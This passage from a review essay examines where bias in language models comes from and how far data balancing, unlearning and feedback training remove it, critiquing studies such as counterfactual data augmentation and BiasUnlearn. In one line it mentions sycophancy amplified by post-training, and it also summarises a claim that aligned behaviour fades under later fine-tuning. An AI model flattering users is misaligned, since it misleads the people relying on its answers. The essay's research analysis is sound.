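*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) holds that models' responses are partly descriptive, reflecting what is common, and partly prescriptive, reflecting what people value.

Other results favour Resnik. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer AI agent among agents that shared their reasoning only with those who followed an unstated rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Some of the established agents also had habits that nobody enforced. Newcomers that followed the rule well tended to copy these habits too, even when they had an added component for working out the rule.

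The next experiment limited answers to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet first, so copying the habits left less room for the answer. The newcomers did not discard the habits and keep only the rule. With the strongest model working out the rule, both their accuracy and their rule-following fell by more than half. Children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside.

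This resembles the confusion Resnik describes between what is common and what is required. But the rules were deliberately arbitrary, and the agents had to infer them from a few conversations. Norms against prejudice should be easier to learn, because people state them openly and argue about them at length.

A model may also learn only some people's norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' estimates with surveys and finds that the estimates differ too little between societies. In 16 societies, asking in the local language removed 22% of this shortfall for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. These models had evidently learned more about local norms than their answers in English showed. But their estimates of how Algeria and Saudi Arabia differ were almost unrelated to the surveyed differences,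 whether the questions were in English or Arabic.

### From association to unfair conduct

A model that associates nurses with women doesn't necessarily treat anyone unfairly. It may use the association to interpret a novel from the 1950s but ignore it when ranking job applicants. By Resnik's own measure of harmful bias, a learned association is harmful only when the model uses it where it shouldn't. The measure compares a model's output with the output it would give without information it ought not to use, such as race. The printed formula takes the inverse of the difference between the two outputs, which would give the highest bias to a model that ignores race completely. Resnik presumably means bias to increase with the difference.

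A model could still produce biased text after careful post-training. *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024) points out that fine-tuning changes how a model responds to prompts like those it was fine-tuned on, but that the new preferences largely disappear on other prompts. It adds that researchers have no agreed way to choose test prompts, so they can easily find a large effect. Good results on familiar prompts can therefore be misleading, as can bad results on unusual ones.

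When readers of his drafts asked for evidence of harm, Resnik found hardly any systematic studies of real-world harm from biased language models, and nearly all the research consisted of laboratory tests. He responds that drug companies often delay or abandon a drug when laboratory results are worrying. That comparison is a good reason for caution, but it does not show how often biased associations lead to unfair decisions. Resnik also addresses the objection that people are biased too. He replies that we have long experience of human prejudice and know better what to expect from it, and that a model's design can be changed.

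Even if every premise held, the argument would show only that some bias is inevitable, not how much. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports how often models' decisions favoured or went against different groups. For Hispanic people, the net result was −15.8 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2, −4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −3.3 for Gemini 3 Flash. For Muslims, all three models' results were positive. All three learned by predicting human text, so that cannot explain why DeepSeek's figure for Hispanic people is nearly four times Claude's. The cause must be something developers do differently, such as their choice of data or their post-training.

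Resnik limits his argument to general-purpose models pretrained on a huge and mostly unselected sample of text. He allows that selected material might produce less bias, so his argument doesn't rule out training a new model on chosen text, as long as people supply the distinctions that the training objective doesn't make.

### Bias that enters before there is a dataset

Training data can only include text that people have written and digitized. *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity* (Bella, Helm and colleagues, 2024) uses the number of Wikipedia articles as a rough guide to how much digital text a language has. The table's first three columns give the paper's figures, and the last is calculated from them.

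| Language | Speakers | Wikipedia articles | Articles per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breton | 200,000 | 78,361 | 392 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 50,000 | 15,859 | 317 |
| Swahili | 80 million | 76,417 | 1.0 |
| Bengali | 300 million | 134,966 | 0.4 |
| Hausa | 77 million | 21,190 | 0.3 |

Breton and Gaelic have few speakers but much more economic and cultural support than most small languages elsewhere. Sampling the web more evenly would not add much Hausa to the training data if there is little Hausa text online. Some of the text that is labeled as Hausa may be poor machine translation or in another language.

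Developers then filter the text for quality. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) built one common kind of filter by training a classifier on 50,000 documents considered good and 50,000 random web pages. The filter discards documents that score too low. Other filters use a small model fitted to a reference corpus and keep the text it predicts well. Both methods favour text that resembles the reference documents, whatever its other merits.

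*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas, and that filtering removes minority dialects. *Data Caricatures* (2025) finds that open pretraining corpora often under-represent and misrepresent African American Language, the dialect of many Black Americans. The blocked-word list for C4, which Li and colleagues used as their clean text, is known to remove a disproportionate amount of this dialect. *What Are They Filtering Out?* reports that most harmful text passes the quality filters, presumably because prejudiced text can be well written.

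Some philosophers consider this bias unjust as well as inaccurate. Miranda Fricker uses the term epistemic injustice for wrongs done to people as knowers, and *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) applies it to AI. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads others to believe someone less than they should. For example, officials in Flint, Michigan, dismissed residents who complained about foul tap water, which turned out to contain lead. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the concepts to make sense of an experience. *Equity Bias* (Lockwood, 2026) gives Fricker's example of women in the 1960s who were sexually harassed at work but had no words for it.

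A filter that discards text in a dialect as low-quality resembles testimonial injustice, and a more permissive filter would help. Adding data helps less when the people who wrote the text lacked a concept. Even a well-balanced corpus from 1960 would contain almost nothing about sexual harassment, because hardly anyone had named it.

Kay and colleagues also describe cases from 2023 in AI systems. The image generator Midjourney gave Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors broad American smiles. GPT-3.5 reported fewer deaths in an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants when researchers asked in Turkish than in Kurdish. These cases illustrate the idea but don't show how common the problem is.

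Bella and colleagues focus on the concepts that a system is built around. They define language modelling bias as uneven performance across languages under similar test conditions, and measure it by dividing the standard deviation of the performance scores by their average. They argue that more data can in theory fix a gap in the data, but that developers have to change the design if the design itself favours some languages.

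A multilingual dictionary that links words through English is a clear example of this bias. Swahili and Japanese both distinguish cooked from uncooked rice, but a dictionary that links them through the English word "rice" loses the distinction, however many Swahili words it contains. In a test on nine languages, one such dictionary could represent 68% of the correct links for English and about 50% for the Asian languages. Its bias score was 0.120, compared with 0.023 for a later version that was not tied to any one language.

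Translation through English has the same weakness. A French sentence about a female cousin can become an Italian sentence about a male one, because the English word "cousin" doesn't specify gender.

*Diversity and language technology* (2024) extends the criticism to large language models, arguing that some efforts to add underserved languages keep a built-in preference for certain others. The evidence is weaker here. A language model has no fixed list of English concepts, and Bella and colleagues calculated a bias of 0.31 for a small version of Google's PaLM but only 0.05 for its successor, PaLM 2. They acknowledge that these figures largely reflect training data. But some parts of a language model are fixed in advance. The method for splitting words into tokens may suit some languages better than others, and some developers strip accents that carry meaning. Adding text afterwards would not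 fix either problem. The claim that more languages cannot fix a badly designed tool is therefore well supported for dictionaries and for translation through English, but only partly supported for language models.

The dictionaries also cast doubt on Resnik's own suggestion that models separate the conventional meaning of a word from what its context suggests. He notes that nothing in the conventional meaning of "nurse" concerns gender. But someone has to decide what the conventional meanings are, and a database of meanings can favour English. Kraft and Soulier, in *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof*, also reject the idea that adding structured knowledge makes a model free of bias. Conventional meanings change, too, and "nurse" once meant a woman who breastfed or looked after other people's children.

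Lockwood concludes instead that developers should stop trying to remove bias, deliberately add more of it from more perspectives, and let the people affected challenge the result. Yet she also wants AI systems to keep society's bias against human trafficking. Adding perspectives won't identify this as a bias to keep, so people would still have to make that decision.

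## What happens when balanced data is added to a trained model

Resnik's argument still allows people to supply the distinctions that training doesn't make. Counterfactual data augmentation is the simplest attempt at this. A developer lists the words that name a group, replaces them in existing sentences with words for another group, and trains the model on the result. If "he" and "she" then appear equally often with every job, gender should no longer help the model predict what someone does. Görge and colleagues built one of the more careful versions and ran into many problems before they had trained any model.

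### Making the balanced text

They worked with Small Heap, a collection of 50 million tokens of news, Wikipedia articles and other web text. GPT-4.1 first proposed words for each group, and a person then rejected the unsuitable ones. A word had to name the group itself, so "nurse" couldn't stand for women. It also had to be unambiguous, which ruled out "manager" as a word for men. This left 142 pairs for gender, such as "he" and "she".

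The swaps excluded names, because a person named Jordan may be a man or a woman. A swap can therefore turn "John said he was late" into "John said she was late". Age and religion are harder to handle. Only 19 words for middle-aged people remained, since even "parent" fits almost any adult.

Software then searches the text for the listed words. For gender, it found them in about 510,000 sentences, and 72% of the matches were male. The search misses stereotypes that use unlisted words or refer to a group named in the previous sentence. The pipeline also deletes sentences that a language model rates as strongly stereotyped. The model wrongly flagged some sentences, including one that simply described a man as a Muslim Somali immigrant.

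Next comes the swap. "He" is easy, but "her" becomes "his" or "him" depending on the grammar, so the software has to label parts of speech. Ages and religions have no opposites. The basic method picks a word from another group at random, while the improved method asks a language model for the most natural choice 80% of the time. Both produce odd results:

| Original | Basic method | Improved method |
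|---|---|---|
| the fans, especially the kids | the over-70s | the elderly |
| spoiling our children | our midlevels | our millennials |
| Lutheran federal credit union | Satsangi | Jewish |

The improved method skips sentences that contain a year or words like "president" and "war", to avoid changing historical facts. A language model then checks that each new sentence is grammatical and true. A news item about a billionaire investor's plan to split California into six states still got through with "he" changed to "she", although the investor was a real man. The instructions to the language model don't help much, since one of their sample answers turns a Buddhist monk into a Jewish one.

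Finally, one person judged samples of 100 sentences. Leaving a sentence alone counted as correct if a swap would have spoiled it.

| | Sentences changed | Imbalance removed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, basic | 190,000 | 44% | 40% |
| Gender, improved | 80,000 | 63% | 77% |
| Age, basic | 18,000 | 85% | 23% |
| Age, improved | 1,300 | 6% | 78% |
| Religion, basic | 6,100 | 47% | 6% |
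| Religion, improved | 1,200 | 7% | 46% |

For gender, imbalance means how far the male share of the matched words is from 50%. The basic method only changed references to men into references to women, in 190,000 sentences. Judging by the word counts, this probably reversed the imbalance, leaving female words in the majority.

For age and religion, a developer has to choose between text that is more balanced but mostly wrong and text that is more accurate but nearly as skewed as before. Görge and colleagues argue convincingly that this is because writers in English have to mention gender through pronouns, even when it is irrelevant to the subject, but seldom mention someone's age or religion unless it matters. Swapping therefore works best for gender, which is also the bias researchers test most often.

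### How much text it takes

Suppose a corpus has N sentences about nurses and 90% of them say "she". A developer who wants to bring this down to 60% by adding x balanced sentences, half "she" and half "he", needs

(0.9N + 0.5x) ÷ (N + x) = 0.6, so x = 3N

That is three times as many sentences about nurses as the corpus already has, and no amount of balanced text would bring the share all the way to 50%. Text that is skewed the other way is much more efficient. If 90% of the added sentences say "he", then

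(0.9N + 0.1x) ÷ (N + x) = 0.6, so x = 0.6N

Adding N such sentences would give exactly 50%. This is why the classic form of counterfactual data augmentation keeps every original sentence and adds a swapped copy. "More diverse data" usually means text from many sources that are each a little less skewed, which is closer to the first calculation.

Both calculations assume that the model trains on the old and new text together. A developer who adds data to a finished model usually trains it on the new text alone, so the combined proportions no longer determine the result. With enough training, the model would approach the proportion of "he" in the new text, which is 50% if the sentences are balanced, even if there are few of them, and 90% if 90% of them use "he". With only a little training, it would hardly change. The number of passes through the data and the size of each adjustment to the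 model matter as much as the number of sentences.

Gira, Zhang and Lee (2022), in *Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models via Efficient Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 3,680 sentences. Some described people's jobs, with equal numbers of male and female pronouns, and the rest came from CrowS-Pairs, with both versions of each sentence included. The best method adjusted 0.66% of the model's parameters and took about a minute on one graphics card. Averaged over ten runs, the StereoSet score fell from 61.9% to 61.0%, and the gender score fell from 62.7% to 60.3%.

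The effect was small, but the dataset was tiny compared with GPT-2's original training data. The result also depended on which parameters were trained. When Gira and colleagues adjusted the word representations and added new input and output layers, the gender score rose to 66.1% on the same sentences.

### Comparing balanced text with unaltered text

Görge and colleagues fine-tuned three newer models on their gender-balanced text: Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. The dataset had 18.7 million tokens, and by default they trained each model on it for ten passes.

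Most earlier studies compared the fine-tuned model only with the pretrained one and attributed any improvement in its bias score to the balanced text. But fine-tuning on any new text changes a model, so Görge and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on unaltered sentences from Small Heap. Only the difference between the two fine-tuned models can be due to the balancing. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns show what share of the gendered words were female when the model completed prompts such as "The nurse is a".

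| Llama 3.1 8B | CrowS-Pairs, gender | BBQ, gender | Female words, "female" jobs | Female words, "male" jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 64.1% | 0.112 | 71% | 21% |
| Unaltered text | 60.3% | 0.016 | 60% | 20% |
| Basic swaps | 63.1% | 0.056 | 85% | 64% |
| Improved swaps | 62.5% | 0.077 | 74% | 47% |

Compared with the pretrained model, the improved swaps seem to help on both standard tests, but the unaltered text helped more. The other two models show no clear pattern. On CrowS-Pairs, the improved swaps did 2.8 points better than the unaltered text in Llama 3.2 1B and 2.5 points worse in Qwen3.

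These differences are too small to support a firm conclusion. The CrowS-Pairs scores move in steps of 1/320, so the test apparently used 320 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about five points either way. Each version was also trained with only one random seed. (The paper gives the same BBQ score for both pretrained Llama models, which may be a copying error.) Any benefit from balancing the data was therefore too small or too inconsistent for the standard tests to detect, which doesn't mean that balancing failed. A study without the unaltered text for comparison would have reported a success.

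The effect was much clearer on the job prompts. After the improved swaps, Llama 3.1 8B used female words 47% of the time for traditionally male jobs such as engineer, up from 21%. For traditionally female jobs, the share was 74%, compared with 60% after training on unaltered text. Görge and colleagues call this over-correction and attribute it to the swaps, which replaced men with women but never women with men. The new text therefore had more female engineers but no extra male nurses.

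That explanation is plausible, but the result is better than "over-correction" suggests. The gap between the two kinds of job was 50 percentage points in the pretrained model. Training on unaltered text reduced it to 40, and training on the improved swaps reduced it to 27. The model wrote about women more often overall, but the gender it chose also depended less on the job. Swapping in both directions might have kept that weaker dependence without the overall shift towards women.

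Fine-tuning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, from 60.0% to between 53.6% and 54.9%. The unaltered text lowered the score as much as the swapped text did, so the drop came from the further training and not from unnatural sentences in the swapped text.

Görge and colleagues suggest that their dataset was too small to override what the models had learned in pretraining. They add that deleting stereotypes from the dataset could never have done much, because leaving a stereotype out of a few million new words doesn't make a model unlearn it. That takes examples that contradict the stereotype. They recommend finding out which biases a model has and choosing text to counter them, which is different from adding variety in general.

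### Biases that survive balancing

Balancing some features of a text can leave others skewed or skew them further. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, studied this in simpler tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. In one dataset, 2,368 of the 2,381 examples containing "nobody" were contradictions, so a model could do well on those examples just by spotting that word.

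They weighted the existing training examples, without adding any text, so that thousands of words would each appear about equally with every label. To balance "nobody" alone, each of the 13 examples where it doesn't signal a contradiction would have to count about 364 times as much as one where it does. This evens out the totals, but the model still trains on only 13 different exceptions, so it has little to generalise from.

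The weighting reduced the skew of single words in three of the four datasets, but models fine-tuned on two of those three still showed strong, though somewhat weaker, evidence of the old shortcuts. Small models trained from scratch showed evidence of the shortcuts on all three, so pretraining can't be the only cause. Pairs of adjacent words also became more skewed after the weighting. In the dataset with "nobody", their average imbalance rose from 0.059 to 0.122. Serrano and colleagues concluded that altering the distribution of existing data may not be enough to remove bias.

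This objection is stronger against reweighting than against swapping. If a developer adds a copy of every sentence with the gendered words swapped, each phrase occurs equally often with "he" and with "she", however long the phrase. But anything missing from the list of words to swap keeps its old associations. "John" occurs next to "engineer" in both copies, and so do hobbies, schools and expressions that are more common among men. A model could therefore pass a test based on pronouns and still treat John and Joan differently.

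### Whether helping one group harms another

Changing the text about one group might also affect how a model treats others. Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, tested this by cleaning English Wikipedia in three ways:

- deleting sentences that a classifier flagged as stereotyping a group;
- deleting every sentence that mentioned the group;
- swapping references to groups in the same category, such as Christians and Muslims.

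The six groups were women, men, Black people, white people, Christians and Muslims. The researchers trained two small models from scratch on the cleaned text: TinyBERT, with 14 million parameters, and GPT-2, with 124 million. They also continued training pretrained versions on the same text. They then measured StereoSet scores for all six groups, not only the one they had targeted.

The targeted group's score usually moved towards neutral. For example, when GPT-2 was trained on Wikipedia with all sentences mentioning women removed, its score for women was 49.7% instead of 56.3%. This remedy is drastic because the model also lost whatever else those sentences could have taught it.

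In GPT-2 at least, cleaning the text was far more effective before the model had learned from the original. In Zheng and colleagues' tables, averaged over the six groups and the two deletion methods, GPT-2's score for the targeted group moved 2.6 points closer to neutral when it was pretrained on the cleaned text, and only 0.4 points closer with further training. For TinyBERT, the average was about 2.2 points either way. These results don't support the paper's statement that further training generally reduced the scores more than pretraining did.

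Scores for other groups sometimes rose. After further training on text without women, GPT-2's score for men rose from 63.2% to 65.4%. The researchers also trained one larger model, Llama 2 7B, in the same way. Its score for women fell from 70.7% to 66.3% and its score for Muslims fell by four points, but its scores for Black people and Christians each rose by 1.3 points. Zheng and colleagues call such changes side effects and stress that nobody could have predicted them from the removed text.

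Random noise would also produce unpredictable changes. The study used one random seed, 42, for every model, but that doesn't remove the noise, because deleting sentences changes which examples the model processes together at each step. Gira and colleagues' ten runs, which differed only by chance, give a rough idea of how large the noise could be. Their StereoSet scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.5 points for gender and 1.2 to 2.3 for religion.

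Each group's score also depends on few test items. One changed answer moves GPT-2's score for Christians by about 1.2 points, so a single answer could explain the rise for Christians in Llama 2. Six versions of GPT-2 were trained further on all of Wikipedia except the stereotypes about one group, and no other group's score rose by more than 1.2 points in any of them. Some scores rose more in the six versions that used only 5% of Wikipedia. The largest rise was 3.4 points, for Muslims after stereotypes about white people were removed. Chance alone could produce a rise of that size, judging by the spread in Gira and colleagues' religion scores.

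Some scores changed even more after pretraining, but at least one of these changes seems to come from a flawed comparison. TinyBERT's religion score on CrowS-Pairs rose from 47% to between 60% and 63% after pretraining on text without stereotypes about one group, whether that group was women, Black people or Muslims. If the choice of group had caused the rise, the six models' scores should have differed more. The paper also reports identical starting scores for models trained on all of Wikipedia and on 5% of it. At least some of the models trained on cleaned text therefore seem to lack a matching model trained on uncleaned text. Görge and colleagues found the same comparison missing elsewhere.

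Some side effects are probably real. The rise for men after the removal of women is larger than most of the noise in Gira and colleagues' gender scores, and the two are plausibly connected. The effects across unrelated categories are much less certain, and confirming them would require several seeds for each model. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they measured directions of change and not statistical significance. Their advice to check every group after changing the data for one is sensible either way.

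The classifier that picked out the stereotypes may also be unreliable. It was almost perfect on CrowS-Pairs, but sentences written for a test are easier to classify than encyclopedia text. Görge and colleagues tested another stereotype classifier, which was right 93% of the time on StereoSet but only 58% on real text.

### Methods that worked better

Crudely swapping gender words in training data can damage a model's language, partly because the new sentences are short, repetitive or unlike the text the model was trained on earlier. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) presents Context-CDA, a method meant to prevent this. The researchers swapped the gender words in news commentary, then had Llama 3 8B rewrite each sentence with more context.

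They also removed sentences that might confuse the model they wanted to debias. For each sentence, they sampled several rewrites, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the probability was spread over the groups. They discarded the 30% of sentences with the most spread and fine-tuned the model on the rest.

| | StereoSet, gender | Prefers sense to nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 60.0% | 79.9% |
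| BERT, plain swaps | 58.6% | 68.4% |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.8% | 78.7% |
| GPT-2, original | 63.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-2, plain swaps | 57.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.1% | 75.3% |

Context-CDA reduced bias only about a point more than plain swaps. Its main advantage was preserving nearly all of the models' ability to tell sense from nonsense, which fell by 8 to 11 points with plain swaps. Parihar and colleagues found a similar pattern in three other models, the largest with about a billion parameters. But they didn't fine-tune any model on unaltered news commentary, so some of the reduction in bias may come from the fine-tuning itself.

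The largest reductions came from training a model directly against known stereotypes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, used pairs of StereoSet sentences, one stereotyped and one not. Their method, BiasUnlearn, combines three goals: make the stereotyped sentences less probable, make the anti-stereotyped ones more probable, and keep the model's predictions on unrelated text as they were. If r is the probability the new model gives a stereotyped sentence divided by the probability the original gave it, the loss for the first goal is

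loss = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting. With β = 1 and natural logarithms, the loss is 1.39 at the start, when r = 1. It falls to 0.81 when the sentence is half as probable as before, and to 0.19 when it is a tenth as probable. Each further cut gains less, so training has little reason to keep pushing until the model breaks down. If a category's score falls below 50% on a set of check questions, the method exchanges the two sets of sentences, so that the model doesn't end up with the opposite bias.

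Llama 3 8B's StereoSet score fell from 67.7% to 51.7%, and Mistral 7B's from 65.2% to 49.9%. Neither lost more than 1.5 points of language ability. As with BiasGym, the models may partly have learned StereoSet's style of question, but Llama 3's scores on CrowS-Pairs, which played no part in the training, improved as well:

| Llama 3 8B on CrowS-Pairs | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
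| Original | 60.3% | 59.1% | 74.3% |
| Anti-stereotyped sentences only | 40.1% | 55.4% | 51.4% |
| BiasUnlearn | 49.6% | 50.3% | 52.4% |

The middle row shows the results when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on only the anti-stereotyped sentences. Its gender score went well past neutral, as expected when a trained model is fine-tuned only on text skewed the other way. The same method left Mistral's religion score at 71.4%, slightly worse than before. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on equal numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences was safer, but it reduced bias less than BiasUnlearn did.

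Liu and colleagues then took the changes they had trained into the pretrained models and added them to the assistants built on those models. The Llama 3 assistant's StereoSet score fell from 66.0% to 50.8% without further training. They conclude that pretraining embeds bias too deeply for ordinary fine-tuning to remove. The transfer suggests that a pretrained model and its assistant store stereotypes in similar ways. But BiasUnlearn is itself a form of fine-tuning and needs only a few hundred steps, so the stored stereotypes can't be very hard to change.

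This success only partly supports the case for diverse data. The method needs a list of stereotypes, each paired with a sentence that contradicts it, and Liu and colleagues note that existing lists leave out many countries, ethnic groups and religions. A Bengali or Hausa speaker whose group isn't on the list may not benefit.

### When a language model writes the new text

Writing contradicting examples for every group by hand would be slow, so developers have a reason to use a language model instead. Context-CDA balanced the gender words by construction but used Llama 3 8B to add the surrounding detail, and Parihar and colleagues did not report checking that detail for stereotypes. A model might mention children when expanding "She is an engineer" but not when expanding "He is an engineer", which would leave the descriptions unbalanced even though the pronouns were balanced.

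Studies of model-written text suggest that a developer who adds it to the training data may also be adding bias. The first OLMo 7B exaggerated the gender skew in its training data. Going by its average figures, a typical male-dominated job with 75% men in the original text would have 85% in the model's. Adding equal amounts of model-written and human text would make the mixture 80% male, so the larger dataset would be more biased than the human text alone.

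Finished assistants may have different biases from pretrained models. OLMo 3 wrote about women much more often after post-training, so training a new model on its stories could push that model toward writing about women more often instead. Every model in *StereoTales* put non-binary characters in the arts. Asking one of those models for more stories about non-binary people would add text about an under-represented group, but would probably repeat the stereotype. These studies measured only what the models wrote, not how much of the bias a second model would learn from it. But training a model to predict such text rewards it for learning the text's patterns, just as training on human text does.

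Quality checks could make this worse. Görge and colleagues told their language model to choose words that sound natural, and Parihar and colleagues dropped the sentences about which the smaller model was most uncertain. If a model assigns a low probability to a nurse being male, it may well rate a sentence about a male nurse as unnatural or be uncertain about it. The checks would then tend to remove the examples the developer wanted to add. Neither study measured whether this happened, though Parihar and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may discard valuable complex examples.

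Görge and colleagues reduced the risk by giving language models only narrow tasks, most of which a person can check, such as proposing words for a list. Serrano and colleagues avoided machine-written text altogether because it might differ from human writing in ways that are hard to spot. A developer who uses it could at least screen it before training by checking which jobs, traits and settings appear unusually often with each group, as *StereoTales* did.

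## How much later training changes what pretraining taught

BiasUnlearn removed much of a model's measured bias in a few hundred steps because it trained directly against known stereotypes. Ordinary post-training instead aims to make the model follow instructions and give answers people like. If it hardly affects the biases from pretraining, recruiting a wider range of people to write example answers or give feedback won't help much.

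### Swapping instruction data between two models

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether a model's cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining or from instruction data. They took two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B, and two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, which contain example requests with good answers. The usual assistant version of OLMo was fine-tuned on Tulu-2, and that of T5 on Flan. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset with three random seeds, producing twelve models. The biases of these models should group by pretrained model if they come mainly from pretraining, and by instruction dataset if they come mainly from instruction data.

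The researchers tested 32 biases by asking the same question with and without a trigger for the bias. In the test for anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant number), a manager decides what share of some equipment to give to a new project. One version first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. For most biases, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, and it is positive if the model errs in the way people do. A model that chooses 50% without the number and 70% with it scores (70 − 50) ÷ 70 ≈ 0.29.

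Here are the averages over the three seeds for three of the biases:

| | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Endowment effect | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Stereotyping | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

The framing effect depends almost entirely on the pretrained model, but OLMo's score for the endowment effect (overvaluing something because you own it) changed a lot with the instruction data. The stereotyping scores are too close to zero to count as bias under the paper's threshold of 0.088. The study therefore can't show where stereotypes about groups come from, although other researchers cite it in that debate.

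To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as the coordinates of a point and measured how well the points separate into groups. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other models in its own group and b its average distance to the models in the other group. Then

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

The average over all the models is close to 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 if they overlap. The average was 0.104 for groups based on pretraining, 0.028 for groups based on instruction data, and 0.014 for random groups.

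Grouping the models by pretraining clearly worked better than grouping them by instruction data, but both silhouette values are low. Models with different pretraining were on average only 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. For instruction data, the difference was 4%, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers used a separate score for every scenario instead of 32 averages, the silhouettes were 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data. Both were significant, so instruction data had some effect. The random seed also affected the results. OLMo's scores for status-quo bias after training on Tulu-2 were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 in three runs that differed only in their seed.

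"Pretraining" here also covers more than the training text. T5 is larger than OLMo, has a different architecture, and learned mainly by filling in missing passages. Any of these differences could affect its biases. Itzhak and colleagues also tested six versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are more alike, and got 0.096 for pretraining and 0.014 for instruction data, though the paper doesn't mark either figure as significant.

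Itzhak and colleagues report six scores from before fine-tuning, covering three of the biases, and five of the six could not be distinguished from zero. OLMo's score for accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions rose from 0.00 before fine-tuning to 0.53 after. They suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning brings out. The study of sycophancy found something similar, a faint internal trace in pretrained models that post-training amplified. But Itzhak and colleagues did not look for such traces, and their results are equally consistent with fine-tuning having produced these biases, while the pretrained model affected which ones appeared.

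### What feedback training leaves alone

One reason for biases to survive post-training is the formula that developers commonly use for learning from human feedback. They first train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The assistant then learns to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the assistant's answer, and r is the reward model's score. π is the probability that the assistant now gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability before this stage began. The first term rewards answers that people like. The second penalizes moving away from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the assistant may drift into strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

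The best possible solution has a simple form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β)

Suppose a model makes 80% of the engineers in its stories men (the numbers are invented). If the reward model scores stories about male and female engineers equally, the exponential factors cancel and the split stays at 80:20. If it scores stories about women one point higher and β is 1, the odds of a woman are multiplied by 2.7, and women make up 40% of the engineers. With β at 0.1, the odds are multiplied by about 22,000, and practically every engineer is a woman.

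The penalty therefore doesn't protect a bias that the reward model clearly marks down. It preserves the biases that the reward ignores. Raters usually compare a few answers at a time, and nobody can see from one story about a male engineer that 80% of the engineers are men. A more diverse group of raters would have the same difficulty unless developers showed them many answers together. (Real training only approximates this solution, and some developers leave the penalty out.)

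The reward can also introduce bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes work by Mire and colleagues in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American Language and frequently preferred texts closer to the English of white Americans. Training with such reward models would push the assistant further from the dialect.

### Why the lessons of a small dataset may fade

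Changes that post-training makes to a model's behaviour may also not last. People often fine-tune a finished assistant for their own purposes, and this may weaken what it learned from a small dataset more than what it learned from a large one. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to derive this mathematically in *Language Models Resist Alignment*.

They treat a language model as a way of compressing text, because a model that predicts text better needs fewer bits to store it. They then consider a large dataset (such as the pretraining text), a small one (such as the post-training data) and an even smaller third dataset that disturbs the model. As the third dataset grows, the model's fit to the other two changes at different rates:

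change in fit to the small dataset ÷ change in fit to the large dataset ≈ C × k

where k is the size of the large dataset divided by that of the small one, and C is a constant. If pretraining used a trillion tokens and post-training a billion, k is 1,000. Leaving C aside, the model would lose its fit to the post-training data 1,000 times as fast. An assistant that had learned in post-training to write about female engineers might then lose the habit during unrelated training that barely affected its older associations.

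This calculation makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the three datasets are unrelated, that the probabilities of the texts in each follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are much more common than the rest, and that the model learns from all three datasets together. In practice, developers train on them one after another. As Biderman and colleagues note, later text tends to have more influence than earlier text, which could offset some of the advantage of a larger dataset.

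The ratio in the proof's final expressions, (k + α²) ÷ (α² − 1), also depends on α, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly over the texts. With k at 1,000, the ratio is 335 if α is 2 but only 11 if α is 10, and the proof assumes that α is large. The paper also subtracts the compression rate from a constant, so a higher result should mean a better fit, but the text interprets it as a worse one, which seems to be a mistake. A small dataset plausibly loses out more easily, but this derivation doesn't give a usable estimate of how much more easily.

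The result also concerns only what happens when training continues. It doesn't imply that post-training has little effect in the first place.

### Covert bias against dialects

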